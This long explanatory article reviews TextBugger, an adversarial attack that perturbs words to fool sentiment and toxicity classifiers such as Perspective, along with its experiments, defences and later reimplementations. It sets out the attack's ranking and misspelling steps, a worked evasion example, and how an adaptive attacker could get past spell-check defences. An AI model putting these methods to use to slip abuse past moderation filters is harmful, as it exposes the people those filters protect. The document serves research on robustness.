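# TextBugger: an adversarial text attack on sentiment and toxicity classifiers

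## The problem in 2018 and how the attack works

TextBugger is a method for altering a few words of a text, mostly by misspelling them, so that an automatic classifier mislabels the text while people still read it correctly. Researchers call a text altered this way an adversarial text. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and tests it on classifiers for sentiment and toxic comments. Li, Ji and colleagues presented the work in February 2019 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a computer security conference.

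A sentiment classifier labels a passage, such as a film review, typically as positive or negative, and gives a confidence value for each label. Companies use these classifiers to track opinion about their products, and recommendation sites use them when ranking films or goods. A toxicity classifier detects abusive language in a similar way. The best known is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The New York Times was among the publishers that built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service.

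An abusive commenter wants to get insults past a toxicity filter. This is hard because the target must still be able to read them.

### Earlier attacks

Most work on adversarial inputs before 2018 dealt with images, and the usual technique for images does not carry over to text. An image is a grid of numbers. An attacker who can compute the model's gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes, can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the model err, and a viewer won't notice. Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot shift "awful" by a tiny numerical amount, as they can a pixel. Readers also see every change to a text, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

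Classifiers convert each word into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it, which offers a way round the first difficulty. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, added gradient noise to the word vectors and then replaced each altered vector with the nearest real word. The lookup is the weak point because the nearest word may not fit the sentence. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) also argues that the method treats all words as equally vulnerable and replaces them all, which produces nonsense.

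Misspelling a word doesn't require working in vector space. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took sample phrases from Perspective's demonstration page and altered the rude words by hand. Changing "stupid" to "stuipd" in "It's stupid and wrong" lowered the toxicity score from 89% to 17%. Doubling one letter in "idiot" lowered another phrase's score from 84% to 20%, and putting a dot inside "stupid" lowered a third's from 86% to 2%. An alteration that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of useful misspellings. Random misspellings were less effective, and the attacker had to search for a good one. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), a paper about fooling the same service with negated insults, reported no significant improvement since the 2017 demonstration.

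Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, automated the search with a program named DeepWordBug. It first scores each word for its influence on the classifier. The simplest of its four scores replaces the word with a marker for "unknown" and records how far the model's confidence falls. The others take the text before or after the word and compare the model's output with and without the word included. DeepWordBug then makes a random letter edit (a swap, substitution, deletion or insertion) in the highest-scoring words until it reaches a fixed limit on edits. With a limit of 30, the best of the four scores cut the accuracy of a word-based model by 68% on average across eight datasets.

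TextBugger keeps this two-step plan but first searches for the important sentences. Besides editing a word's letters, it can replace the word with another real word, and it tests each edit against the model instead of choosing one at random.

### The problem stated formally

Let $F$ be the classifier and $x$ a text with the correct label $y$. The attacker looks for an altered text $x_{adv}$ that meets two conditions:

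$$F(x_{adv}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad S(x, x_{adv}) \geq \epsilon$$

The first condition says that the label is wrong. The second says that the two texts remain similar, where $S$ is a similarity function and $\epsilon$ is the lowest acceptable value. To compute $S$, Li and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a passage into a vector $p$ intended to capture its meaning. They then took the cosine of the angle between the vectors of the two texts:

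$$S = \frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert q \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. TextBugger sets the similarity threshold $\epsilon$ at 0.8 to balance the quality of the altered texts against the strength of the attack. Cosine similarity is a proxy for sameness of meaning, so a high value does not prove that a reader would understand the two texts the same way.

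Applying the first condition to Perspective requires a threshold, because the service returns a score and no label. Li and colleagues treated a toxicity score of 22% as 78% non-toxic, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Not all users of the service choose that value. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers set their thresholds study by study, often without reporting them. One moderation system may therefore flag a text that evades another, even when both use the same scores.

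### The white-box attack

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can compute its gradients. The attacker takes the steps below, where $F_y(x)$ is the model's confidence in the correct label.

1. For every word $x_i$, compute a word importance score, the partial derivative $C_{x_i} = \partial F_y(x) / \partial x_i$. It measures how strongly the confidence in $y$ responds to a small change in that word's vector.
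2. Sort the words from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Take the first word, generate several slightly changed versions of it (the paper calls these bugs), put each into the text, and keep the one that lowers $F_y$ the most.
4. Compare the new text with the original. If the similarity has dropped to the threshold, give up. If the label has changed, stop with a success. Otherwise go on to the next word in the list.

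The formula in the first step leaves open how to reduce each word's derivative to a single number for sorting. A word enters the model as a vector, 300 numbers long in the experiments, so its derivative is also a list of 300 numbers. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), which compared search strategies for attacks of this family, used the length of the gradient vector in its own gradient ranking. This length shows how sensitive the model is to a word, but not whether the word supports the label or counts against it.

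### The black-box attack

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send texts to the model and read its output. Attackers normally have only this access to a commercial service, which may also limit the number of free requests. Without gradients, the attacker measures the influence of each part of the text by removing it and seeing how the output changes.

1. Split the document into sentences and send each one to the model alone. The score of sentence $s_i$ is $F_y(s_i)$, the confidence that this sentence by itself has the document's label.
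2. Discard every sentence that gets a different label, and sort the rest by score.
3. In the top sentence, delete each word in turn and record the fall in confidence:

$$C_{w_j} = F_y(w_1, \dots, w_m) - F_y(w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}, w_{j+1}, \dots, w_m)$$

4. Work down the words from the largest fall to the smallest, choosing bugs and checking the result exactly as in the white-box attack. When the words of one sentence run out, move to the next sentence.

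The first two steps are based on a sensible guess that most sentences in a review describe facts and only a few give the verdict. But a sentence classified on its own may get a label that doesn't fit its meaning in context, for instance when its irony depends on the sentence before. If no sentence gets the document's label on its own, the procedure has no sentences to change and fails.

The attack also needs confidence values. Li and colleagues define their black-box attacker as someone who sees "the prediction or confidence scores", but if a service returned only labels, the attacker would not have $F_y$ and could not compute either ranking.

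Both versions are greedy, meaning that they change one word at a time and never revise an earlier change. They do not recompute the ranking after a change, and if the chosen bug pushes the similarity too low, the attack ends, even where a milder bug might have passed. Yoo and colleagues tested the effect of ranking words only once in experiments that replaced words in Yelp reviews with near-synonyms to fool BERT, a language model from Google. A greedy search that reconsidered every word after each change succeeded on 39.5% of the reviews and needed 810 queries on average, while ranking the words once, by deletion, succeeded on 33.7% with 189 queries. An attacker with a limited number of queries would probably accept the lower success rate.

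### The five bugs

TextBugger has four ways to misspell a word and one way to replace it.

| Bug | Change | Limit | "foolish" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | Put a space inside the word | Only words shorter than six characters | f oolish |
| Delete | Drop a random letter | Never the first or last letter | folish |
| Swap | Exchange two neighbouring letters | Only words longer than four letters; first and last letters stay put | fooilsh |
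| Substitute-C | Use a look-alike character or a neighbouring key | None stated | fo0lish |
| Substitute-W | Use one of the word's five nearest neighbours among GloVe word vectors | None stated | silly |

TextBugger limits inserted spaces to short words because a long word might split into two real words. The paper's own illustrations exceed this limit by putting spaces inside "foolish", "awfully" and "cliches", which have seven letters each. The sample attacks printed in full stay within it, with "aw ful" and "wea k".

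Misspellings work because word-based classifiers of the period relied on a fixed dictionary. Each word in the dictionary had its own vector, and all other words, called out-of-vocabulary words, shared a single "unknown" vector. As Gao and colleagues point out, there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings. A dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words, so a random misspelling almost never produces another word in it. A person can still read "fooilsh" as "foolish", but the model gets the "unknown" vector and loses the evidence the word carried.

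The choice of misspelling should therefore matter little against a classifier of this kind, since "folish" and "fooilsh" produce the same input. Gao and colleagues observed this when they compared their four kinds of letter edit. TextBugger tests several bugs and keeps the best, which is more useful against services whose inner workings are unknown, such as Perspective, where some misspellings had worked and others had not. The dictionary does not fully explain why misspellings work, because DeepWordBug cut the accuracy of a character-based model, which has no word dictionary, by 48% on average.

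Substitute-W works differently, because the replacement is normally a real word with its own vector. It depends on words with neighbouring vectors having similar meanings, but GloVe, the set of vectors from Stanford that the paper uses, also places some opposites close together. Li and colleagues rejected word2vec, an older set, because it places "better" close to "worst", yet they wrote that GloVe's neighbours are "guaranteed to be semantically similar". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) had already listed "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five GloVe neighbours nearest to "expensive". Vectors learned from the words that appear around each word tend to put opposites together, because opposites turn up in the same kinds of sentence.

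The selection rule makes this worse because it favours the candidate that lowers the model's confidence the most, and antonyms are very effective at lowering it. If "inexpensive" replaces "expensive" in a complaint about prices, a classifier that changes its answer has not made a mistake. Only the similarity threshold can reject such a substitution, and changing one word in a long review may not reduce the cosine similarity much.

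### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "The plot is awful and the acting weak" negative with a confidence of 0.95 (all numbers in this example are invented). Because the text is a single sentence, the sentence step changes nothing and the attacker goes straight to the words.

Deleting "awful" lowers the confidence to 0.60, which gives the word an importance score of 0.35. Deleting "weak" lowers it to 0.80, for a score of 0.15. Deleting any of the other six words makes almost no difference. TextBugger therefore alters "awful" first, because it has the highest score.

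The attacker now tests five versions of "awful" in the full sentence: "aw ful", "awul", "afwul", "awfu1" and, from the word vectors, perhaps "dreadful". Suppose "aw ful" works best, lowering the confidence to 0.55. This is still above 0.5, so the label remains negative. The attacker keeps the change and moves on to "weak". With only four letters, the word is too short for a swap, so there are four bugs to test. The best of them, "wea k", lowers the confidence to 0.42, and the classifier now rates the sentence positive at 0.58.

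If the cosine similarity between the two versions is still above 0.8, the attack has succeeded with "The plot is aw ful and the acting wea k". It took 18 queries, with one for the original sentence, eight for the deletions and nine for the bugs.

### Does the cost grow more slowly than the text?

Li and colleagues say that the computation the attack needs is "sub-linear to the text length", meaning that it grows more slowly than the text does. They present this efficiency as one of three advances over earlier work, along with effectiveness and readability. For a black-box attacker, the number of queries is the natural measure of effort, and it is easy to count.

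The IMDB film reviews that the paper uses average about 216 words. A review of that length might have 12 sentences of 18 words, and changing three words might be enough to fool the classifier. An attacker who ranked every word would then need 216 deletion queries, plus 15 to test five bugs for each of the three words, or 231 in total. Ranking the sentences first would take 12 queries. If the top-ranked sentence contained all three words, the attacker would need 18 more queries to rank its words and 15 to test the bugs, for a total of 45, about a fifth as many.

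This is a real saving, but it depends on the "if". When the attacker has to open three sentences, the count rises to 81. When all 12 are necessary it reaches 243, more than without the sentence step. In general, for $n$ sentences of $m$ words each, with $k$ sentences opened and $c$ words changed, the count is about

$$n + km + 5c$$

The first term is the problem. Longer documents have more sentences, not longer ones, so $n$ grows in proportion to length. In the favourable case, a review twice as long would need 57 queries. That is far less than double 45, which may be what the authors had in mind, but every further 216 words add another 12 queries, so the growth is linear. The model also has to process the entire document once, sentence by sentence, before the attacker changes anything. The algorithm therefore does not guarantee sub-linear growth in queries, and it can need more of them than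 the plain ranking.

The paper supports the claim with timings in seconds. On Microsoft's and Google's sentiment services, Li and colleagues found that the time per adversarial text generally rose with length for documents of up to 200 words. On IBM's service, it rose up to about 60 words and then fluctuated. They attributed the rise to the search for important sentences, which takes longer in a longer document. This is the linear term mentioned earlier.

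*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) likewise reported that the number of queries was "almost linear" in text length for its attack, TextFooler, which also ranks words by deletion but has no sentence step. Yoo and colleagues derived that the number of queries grows linearly for greedy attacks that rank words once, and their measurements confirmed it.

Goodman, Lv and Wang (2020), in *FastWordBug*, counted the model calls that TextBugger and DeepWordBug made on 200 texts from each of two collections. They gave both methods the same letter edits so that the counts would reflect how each one picks words. They were promoting a faster method of their own, though they also thanked Li and Ji for their help. On short news items from AG's News, TextBugger needed about 70 calls per text and DeepWordBug about 92. On IMDB reviews, which are roughly five times as long, TextBugger needed 552 calls with one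 model and 570 with the other, against 608 and 571 for DeepWordBug. The comparison between collections is rough because their tasks differ, but TextBugger's calls rose about eightfold for a fivefold increase in length, and its advantage over DeepWordBug shrank from nearly a quarter to under a tenth on the long documents, where a sentence filter ought to help most.

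## The original experiments and what they showed

Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on three English datasets. Two contain film reviews. IMDB has 50,000, split evenly between training and testing, and Rotten Tomatoes has 10,662 snippets that average 32 words. The third, from a competition on the data science site Kaggle, contains Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked for six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats. Li and colleagues merged the six into a single "toxic" label and added an equal number of non-toxic comments, for 12,630 of each, none longer than 200 words.

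For the white-box attack, the researchers trained their own three classifiers on each collection. The simplest, logistic regression, adds up weighted evidence from the input. A convolutional neural network (CNN) detects short phrases that help identify the class, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the text in order, carrying information forward from earlier words. The two networks followed designs from 2014 and 2015.

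For the black-box attack, Li and colleagues chose ten sentiment targets, including services from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and five toxicity targets, including Perspective. They count these as 15 "real-world online" systems in the paper and give the same number in the slides for their conference talk, but only 12 were online services with a model built by the vendor. Two of the others were fastText, a text classification program from Facebook. For sentiment, they used a fastText model file that Facebook offers for download. An attack on it took 0.03 seconds per review, compared with 4.61 seconds for the fastest online service. For toxicity, they trained fastText themselves on the Kaggle comments. They also trained the remaining system, IBM's Natural Language Classifier, a service that learns from examples the customer supplies.

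### Success rates

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier gets wrong after the attack alters them. The table gives selected results. The rival attack is the gradient-noise method of Gong and colleagues in the first three rows and DeepWordBug in the others.

| Target | Data | Accuracy before attack | TextBugger's success rate | Rival's success rate | Words TextBugger changed |
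|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (white-box) | IMDB | 82.1% | 95.2% | 41.1% | 4.9% |
| CNN (white-box) | IMDB | 89.4% | 90.5% | 36.2% | 4.2% |
| LSTM (white-box) | IMDB | 90.7% | 86.7% | 31.5% | 6.9% |
| Amazon (black-box) | IMDB | 75.3% | 100% | 68.1% | 1.2% |
| Microsoft Azure (black-box) | IMDB | 89.6% | 100% | 56.3% | 5.7% |
| Google (black-box) | IMDB | 85.3% | 70.1% | 43.6% | 1.9% |
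| Perspective (black-box) | Kaggle | 98.7% | 60.1% | 33.5% | 5.6% |

In the white-box tests, Li and colleagues also tried changing 10% of the words at random, which never fooled a model on more than 2.7% of the texts. TextBugger fooled the models on most of the IMDB reviews while changing fewer words, so the choice of words matters. The words it ranked highest were ones a reader would expect, such as "awful", "worst" and "terrible".

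Li and colleagues concluded that the linear model, logistic regression, was easier to fool than the two neural networks, but their results support this only for the film reviews. On the toxic comments, the attack succeeded on 94.8% of texts with the LSTM and 92.3% with logistic regression. Some of the white-box figures are also uncertain. For the LSTM on Rotten Tomatoes, the main results give a success rate of 80.2%, while the transfer table gives 88.2% for what should be the same test.

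The paper's abstract highlights the result on Amazon's service. The attack needed an average of 4.61 seconds per review and changed 1.2% of the words, which is two or three words in a 216-word review. In one printed example, Amazon's classifier rated a review as 100% negative. After three changes, to "Unf0rtunately", "terrib1e" and "wea k", it rated the review as 89% positive.

Li and colleagues do not say how many texts they sent to each service, so it is hard to judge how precise the 100% success rate is. The limits on free requests may have kept the samples small. A perfect score on 50 reviews, for example, would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 94%.

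On toxicity the attack did less well. Its success rates ran from 58.2% to 82.1%, compared with 65.5% to 100% on the sentiment targets. For a site that relies on a filter, the more useful number is the accuracy under attack, meaning the share of all test texts that the model still labels correctly. With an original accuracy $A$ and an attack success rate $r$, it is

$$A_{adv} = A\,(1 - r)$$

For Perspective this gives 0.987 × 0.399, or about 39%. The service would still have labelled about two in five comments correctly, which is poor for a filter but far from total failure.

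In one toxicity test, TextBugger's changes were arguably too large to call slight. Against Aylien's detector, it changed 32% of the words and succeeded 68.4% of the time. The Kaggle comments average 55 words, so that is about 18 words per comment.

### The comparison with DeepWordBug

TextBugger succeeded more often than DeepWordBug in all 25 black-box comparisons. The gap was widest on TheySay, a sentiment service, where the success rates on IMDB were 94.3% for TextBugger and 9.5% for DeepWordBug. It was narrowest on the ParallelDots toxicity service, where the rates were 82.1% and 79.3%.

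However, the comparison with DeepWordBug is not entirely even. Gao and colleagues had used one kind of letter edit throughout a run, up to a fixed limit. Li and colleagues made DeepWordBug change 10% of the words in every text, with a randomly chosen bug for each word. It therefore changed about 22 words in an average IMDB review, even if the label had changed after the second. TextBugger stops as soon as the label changes, so its smaller share of changed words partly reflects the fixed 10% setting.

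The random choice of bugs probably matters more for the success rate. On Azure and Amazon, TextBugger mostly inserted spaces, while on IBM's sentiment service and fastText it mostly used look-alike or neighbouring characters. An attack that picks bugs at random will often pick one that the service still classifies correctly. This supports testing each bug against the model. But TextBugger differs from the DeepWordBug set-up in several ways, including the sentence filter and the option of replacing whole words, and Li and colleagues did not remove these parts one at a time to see what each contributed.

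TextBugger was also faster than DeepWordBug, taking 4.61 seconds per review against 43.98 on Amazon, and 33 against 267 on Google. Goodman and colleagues later found a much smaller gap, under 10%, when they counted model calls on IMDB reviews. Li and colleagues report time but not model calls, so it is unclear how much of the speed advantage would remain under equal settings.

The reported figures for the share of words changed are not always reliable either. For Azure on Rotten Tomatoes, Li and colleagues give 7% in the text and 4.2% in the table. The difference is about one word in a 32-word snippet, so it doesn't affect the argument much.

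Some of TextBugger's word replacements changed only the capitalisation. In one example, it changed "no" to "No", which Li and colleagues counted as substituting a neighbouring word. They found that changes of capitalisation were common in successful attacks on both their own models and the online services. They guessed that the word vectors treat "no" and "No" as separate words. If so, a developer could remove this weakness by converting all text to lower case.

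All of these attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success, although Li and colleagues call the results "targeted" in their conclusion. Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same when a classifier has only two labels, but they differ for a service such as ParallelDots, whose sentiment classifier also has a "neutral" label. Turning a negative review neutral is probably easier than turning it positive, and the paper does not include an explanation of how such cases were counted.

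### Transfer to other models

An attacker who can't send many queries to a service could prepare texts using their own model and hope that they also fool the service. Li and colleagues tested this, which is called transfer, by giving the texts they had made against their own three models to the other models and to the online services.

On sentiment, between 14.5% and 39.5% of the adversarial texts made against one model also fooled another. Amazon's service mislabelled 19% to 25% of the reviews transferred from other models, while the direct attack fooled it every time on IMDB. On toxicity, the transfer rate ranged from 21.5% to 54.3% and was highest for texts made against logistic regression and sent to ParallelDots. Perspective mislabelled 23.1% to 38.1% of the texts transferred to it.

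The highest toxicity figures need some caution because they come from ParallelDots and Aylien, which were also the least accurate services on unaltered comments, with error rates of 27.6% and 25.5%. Li and colleagues do not say whether they excluded comments that a service had mislabelled before any alteration. If they included them, ordinary errors could account for about half of the 54.3%. Some of the sentiment results suggest that they excluded such errors. Azure mislabelled 32.5% of the unaltered Rotten Tomatoes snippets but only 17.7% of those altered to fool the LSTM, which would be odd if existing errors counted as successes.

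DeepWordBug's texts seem to have transferred better in its own tests. Gao and colleagues found that texts made against one LSTM cut the accuracy of other LSTMs from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. Their models were more alike, which helps transfer. Another likely reason is that TextBugger stops as soon as the label changes. This keeps the text readable but leaves it only just past one model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary may well be elsewhere. An attacker who planned to rely on transfer would do better to keep altering the text after the label changes.

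### The user study

The paper reports high similarity scores between the original and adversarial texts. For IMDB, almost 90% of the white-box adversarial texts scored at least 0.9. The scores are high partly because TextBugger stops attacking any text whose score falls to 0.8. Longer texts also help keep the scores high. On IBM's and Microsoft's services, Li and colleagues found that the number of changed words rose with the length of the review, but the similarity did not fall.

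Human readers are a better test. Li and colleagues recruited 297 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and collected 3,177 annotations. The workers saw a mixture of original and adversarial texts from IMDB and Kaggle. All the adversarial texts had fooled the model they targeted. The workers labelled each text as positive or negative, or as toxic or non-toxic, and marked any words that looked suspicious. Three people labelled each text, and nobody labelled more than 20 texts.

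The workers correctly labeled 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. Most of the mistakes in both groups were on a few ambiguous texts. This is good evidence that the alterations rarely changed how readers classified a text, but weaker evidence that the meaning stayed the same, because a long review can lose or change a detail and still be obviously negative.

The workers noticed 30.1% of the added bugs, compared with 38.0% of the mistakes already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest bugs to notice and replaced words the hardest. Workers often spotted a zero in place of an "o" but seldom a "1" in place of an "l".

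Li and colleagues describe the bugs as inconspicuous, but an altered text usually contains more than one. If a reader has an independent 30% chance of noticing each bug, the chance of noticing at least one is about 66% with three bugs and 97% with ten, which is roughly how many the white-box attack on IMDB needed. The workers had been told to look for odd words, so casual readers would presumably notice fewer.

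An attacker posting insults doesn't mind if the victim sees a typing error, but one posting fake reviews might, although ordinary reviews contain plenty of errors too.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) compared the human evaluations in 15 earlier attack papers in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. TextBugger's evaluation had by far the most participants, but they pointed out that it judged naturalness only word by word. Nobody asked the workers whether a text as a whole looked tampered with. Dyrmishi and colleagues' own study of other attacks found much less favourable results on that question.

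### Two defences

Li and colleagues also tried two ways of stopping the attack. The first was to run the adversarial texts through Microsoft's online spelling checker before classifying them.

On IMDB, spell-checking the text cut TextBugger's success rate from 100% to 20.8% on Amazon, from 100% to 32.2% on Azure and from 70.1% to 22.2% on Google. It helped less with the toxic comments, where the success rate on Perspective fell from 60.1% to 35.6%. Li and colleagues stress that TextBugger still did better than DeepWordBug, whose success rate on Perspective fell to 16.5%. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of whole-word replacements, which DeepWordBug doesn't use.

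An ordinary spelling checker stopped between two thirds and four fifths of the attacks on IMDB that would otherwise have succeeded. Most of TextBugger's success there therefore came from misspellings that existing software could repair. Li and colleagues do not report how the checker affected the classification of ordinary texts. A company would want to know this before installing one, because the checker might introduce errors by "correcting" slang and names.

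The test also assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the checker. An attacker who could query the whole system, including the checker, would see which bugs survived and keep only those. This would not require a new algorithm, because TextBugger already selects bugs by their effect on the output. Li and colleagues expected attackers to adapt, for instance by replacing more words and misspelling fewer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advised researchers to attack each defence with methods designed to defeat it, and called tests without such methods "of very limited utility". By that standard, the 20.8% is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

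The second defence was adversarial training, which adds adversarial texts with their correct labels to the training data. Li and colleagues added 2,000 of these texts to the 25,000 ordinary IMDB reviews and retrained the models. The attack's success rate against the LSTM fell from 86.7% to 11.6%, and the LSTM's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 90.7% to 88.6%. The success rate fell from 95.2% to 28.0% against logistic regression and from 90.5% to 15.7% against the CNN.

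These results, which look like the best in the paper for a defender, probably overstate the protection. Li and colleagues define the new success rate as the percentage of "the adversarial samples" that the retrained model mislabels. They do not say whether they ran the attack again on the retrained model or kept the test texts separate from the 2,000 used in training. A model that correctly labels a fixed set of altered texts may still be easy to fool with new ones.

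In TextBugger's transfer tests, only 23.8% of the IMDB texts made to fool the LSTM also fooled the CNN, which had received no adversarial training. Switching from the LSTM to the CNN would therefore have removed most of the apparent danger, but the CNN would have been just as vulnerable to new texts made to fool it.

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, measured the same effect directly with TextFooler. They attacked a BERT model trained on IMDB, reducing its accuracy to 3.5%, and saved the adversarial texts. They then retrained the model on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. The new model scored 76.6% on the saved texts, but its accuracy fell to 1.6% when they ran a fresh attack against it. Adversarial training raised a BERT model's accuracy under fresh attacks only from 1.6% to 3.1%.

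Si and colleagues used a different attack and a newer model, so their numbers don't carry over to TextBugger. But their results do show that a fall from 86.7% to 11.6% on old texts could occur with almost no protection against new ones. Li and colleagues themselves noted that a defender needs enough examples of an attack to train on, and that attackers don't usually publish theirs.

### What the companies did

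In a footnote, Li and colleagues write that they reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version. The researchers do not say which companies replied or whether they retested any of the services.

Researchers can no longer repeat some of the tests exactly. IBM withdrew its Natural Language Classifier on August 8, 2022. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw updated Perspective's model over the years without version numbers, so researchers cannot return to the one TextBugger fooled. Microsoft still offers sentiment analysis through Azure but plans to retire it on March 31, 2029.

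## A software recipe, a human-checked benchmark and sturdier classifiers, 2020 to 2022

Until 2020, researchers comparing a new text attack with an older one often had no source code for the older one and had to rebuild it from its published description. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) called this slow and error-prone in *TextAttack*, since papers leave out small details that affect the results. They released a free Python library, also named TextAttack, with 16 published attacks, including TextBugger, rebuilt from shared parts.

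### TextAttack's version of the attack

TextAttack builds every attack from four parts: a goal function that defines success, constraints that rule out texts that have changed too much, a transformation that produces candidate changes, and a search method that determines which words to try and in what order. For TextBugger, the goal is any wrong label, the main constraint is a similarity threshold of 0.8, the transformation makes the five bugs, and the search changes words one at a time in order of importance.

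TextAttack calls a ready-made combination of this kind an attack recipe, and users can run one with a single command. The comments in its current code for the TextBugger recipe quote the original paper, but the recipe's attack differs from the paper's in several ways.

| Feature | Original paper by Li and colleagues | Recipe in TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | White-box or black-box | Black-box only |
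| Black-box ranking | Sentences first, then the words in each | All words of the text together |
| Very common words ("stopwords") | Open to change | Protected from change |
| Character substitutions | Look-alikes and keyboard neighbours | Look-alikes only |
| Source of replacement words | GloVe vectors | Vectors adjusted to separate opposites |
| Word length | Spaces only in words under six characters, swaps only in words over four letters | No limits |
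| A bug that lowers the similarity too far | Ends the attack | Costs the attacker only that bug |

Some of these differences make the recipe weaker or less efficient. Without the sentence step, an attacker may need several times as many queries for a long review. The rule on stopwords also prevents some changes. Li and colleagues had kept stopwords in their texts because they found that these words affect the predictions. Standard lists of stopwords include "no", so a recipe that uses such a list could not change "no" to "No", as the original did.

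Other differences help the attacker. The recipe can still work when no sentence gets the document's label on its own, a case where the original fails. It also has no length limit, so it can turn "hopeless" into "hope less", which a word-based classifier treats as two ordinary words.

The change of word vectors probably helps the altered texts keep their original meaning. According to the settings Morris and colleagues published in 2020, the recipe takes its replacements from vectors that Mrkšić and colleagues had adjusted to push opposites apart. It should therefore be less likely than the original attack to replace "expensive" with "inexpensive".

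The recipe has changed since 2020. The early settings measured a word's importance by replacing it with a marker for "unknown", while the current code deletes the word. The early settings also measured similarity by the angle between the two sentence vectors, while the current code uses the cosine of that angle. The second difference is trivial, because an angular similarity of 0.8 on the usual scale means an angle of 36 degrees, whose cosine is 0.81.

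The TextAttack paper does not show how close its TextBugger recipe comes to the original's success rates. Morris and colleagues compared five of their rebuilt attacks with the published results, but TextBugger was not among them. The comparison shows that rebuilding an attack can greatly change its success rate. A genetic algorithm that replaces words had a published success rate of 97% against an LSTM on IMDB, while TextAttack's version reached 73%, partly because it applied stricter language rules. For TextFooler, the published rate was 99.7% and TextAttack's was 100%.

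Other toolkits have their own versions. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues ran TextBugger and DeepWordBug from the OpenAttack library. That version of DeepWordBug used look-alike characters, and its success rate fell to 6% or less once they converted such characters back to ordinary letters. The conversion would not have undone most of the letter edits in Gao and colleagues' own version of DeepWordBug.

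Later papers that report results "against TextBugger" have therefore often used TextAttack's recipe, or sometimes another toolkit's version. Such results are useful evidence about how a model handles misspellings and replaced words, but they do not repeat the 2018 experiments, and differences of a few points between papers may come from the software.

### AdvGLUE: checking the altered texts with people

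An automatic attack can be counted as a success even when it changes the meaning of the text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to remove such cases from AdvGLUE, the benchmark they introduced in *Adversarial GLUE*. It contains adversarial versions of five tasks from GLUE, a widely used set of English tests for language models. The five include SST-2, in which a model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and MNLI, in which it decides whether one sentence follows from a second, contradicts it or does neither.

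The researchers chose TextBugger as their typo-based attack. They wrote their own version, which kept the original's length limits and keyboard neighbours but left out whole-word replacement, so their results apply only to TextBugger's misspellings.

They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. Attack three models: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and a group of RoBERTa models that decide together.
2. Keep an altered text only if it also fools the two models it was not made for.
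3. Discard it if more than 15% of its words have changed.
4. Show it to five crowd workers. Keep it if at least four agree on a label and that label is the original one.

The raw success rate below is the ordinary attack success rate. The curated rate counts only successes that passed every filter. Of the other attacks, T3 and SCPN change the structure of whole sentences, and CompAttack combines several kinds of word change.

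| Task | TextBugger, raw | TextBugger, curated | Best rival, curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 88.08% | 8.85% | T3, 10.45% |
| MNLI (inference) | 69.35% | 8.94% | SCPN, 6.75% |
| RTE (inference) | 85.89% | 10.03% | SCPN, 8.30% |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 82.54% | 5.87% | T3, 7.59% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 57.92% | 5.87% | CompAttack, 3.05% |

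About nine in ten of TextBugger's successful examples were filtered out. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that around 90% of the examples from existing attacks changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Their own breakdown doesn't support this, because they report that automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples across the attacks before any person saw them.

Of every 100 successful TextBugger texts on SST-2, filters removed about 65 for failing to fool the other models and 22 for having too many changed words. Annotators rejected only three of the rest, leaving ten. On MNLI, the same filters removed about 43 and 38 respectively, and annotators rejected seven.

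The transfer filter does not measure whether people can understand a text, because a text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be readable. The 15% limit is also strict for short texts, since changing two words in a 12-word sentence exceeds it.

A fairer measure of misreading is the share that the annotators rejected among the texts they saw. This works out at about 22% on SST-2 and 35% on MNLI. Even these figures overstate the effect of the misspellings, because people also disagree about ordinary texts. If each annotator independently gives the right label with probability $p$, the chance that at least four of five do so is

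$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p)$$

On unaltered sentences, the qualified workers were right 89.2% of the time on SST-2 and 80.4% on MNLI. With these figures, the formula gives acceptance rates of 91% and 75%, so they would have rejected about 9% and 25% of texts with no changes. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that workers' errors are independent, and some sentences are hard for everyone. But it suggests that the misspellings caused only part of the rejections, which fits reasonably well with the original user study. The annotators never saw the most heavily altered texts, so AdvGLUE doesn't show how readable TextBugger's output is as a whole.

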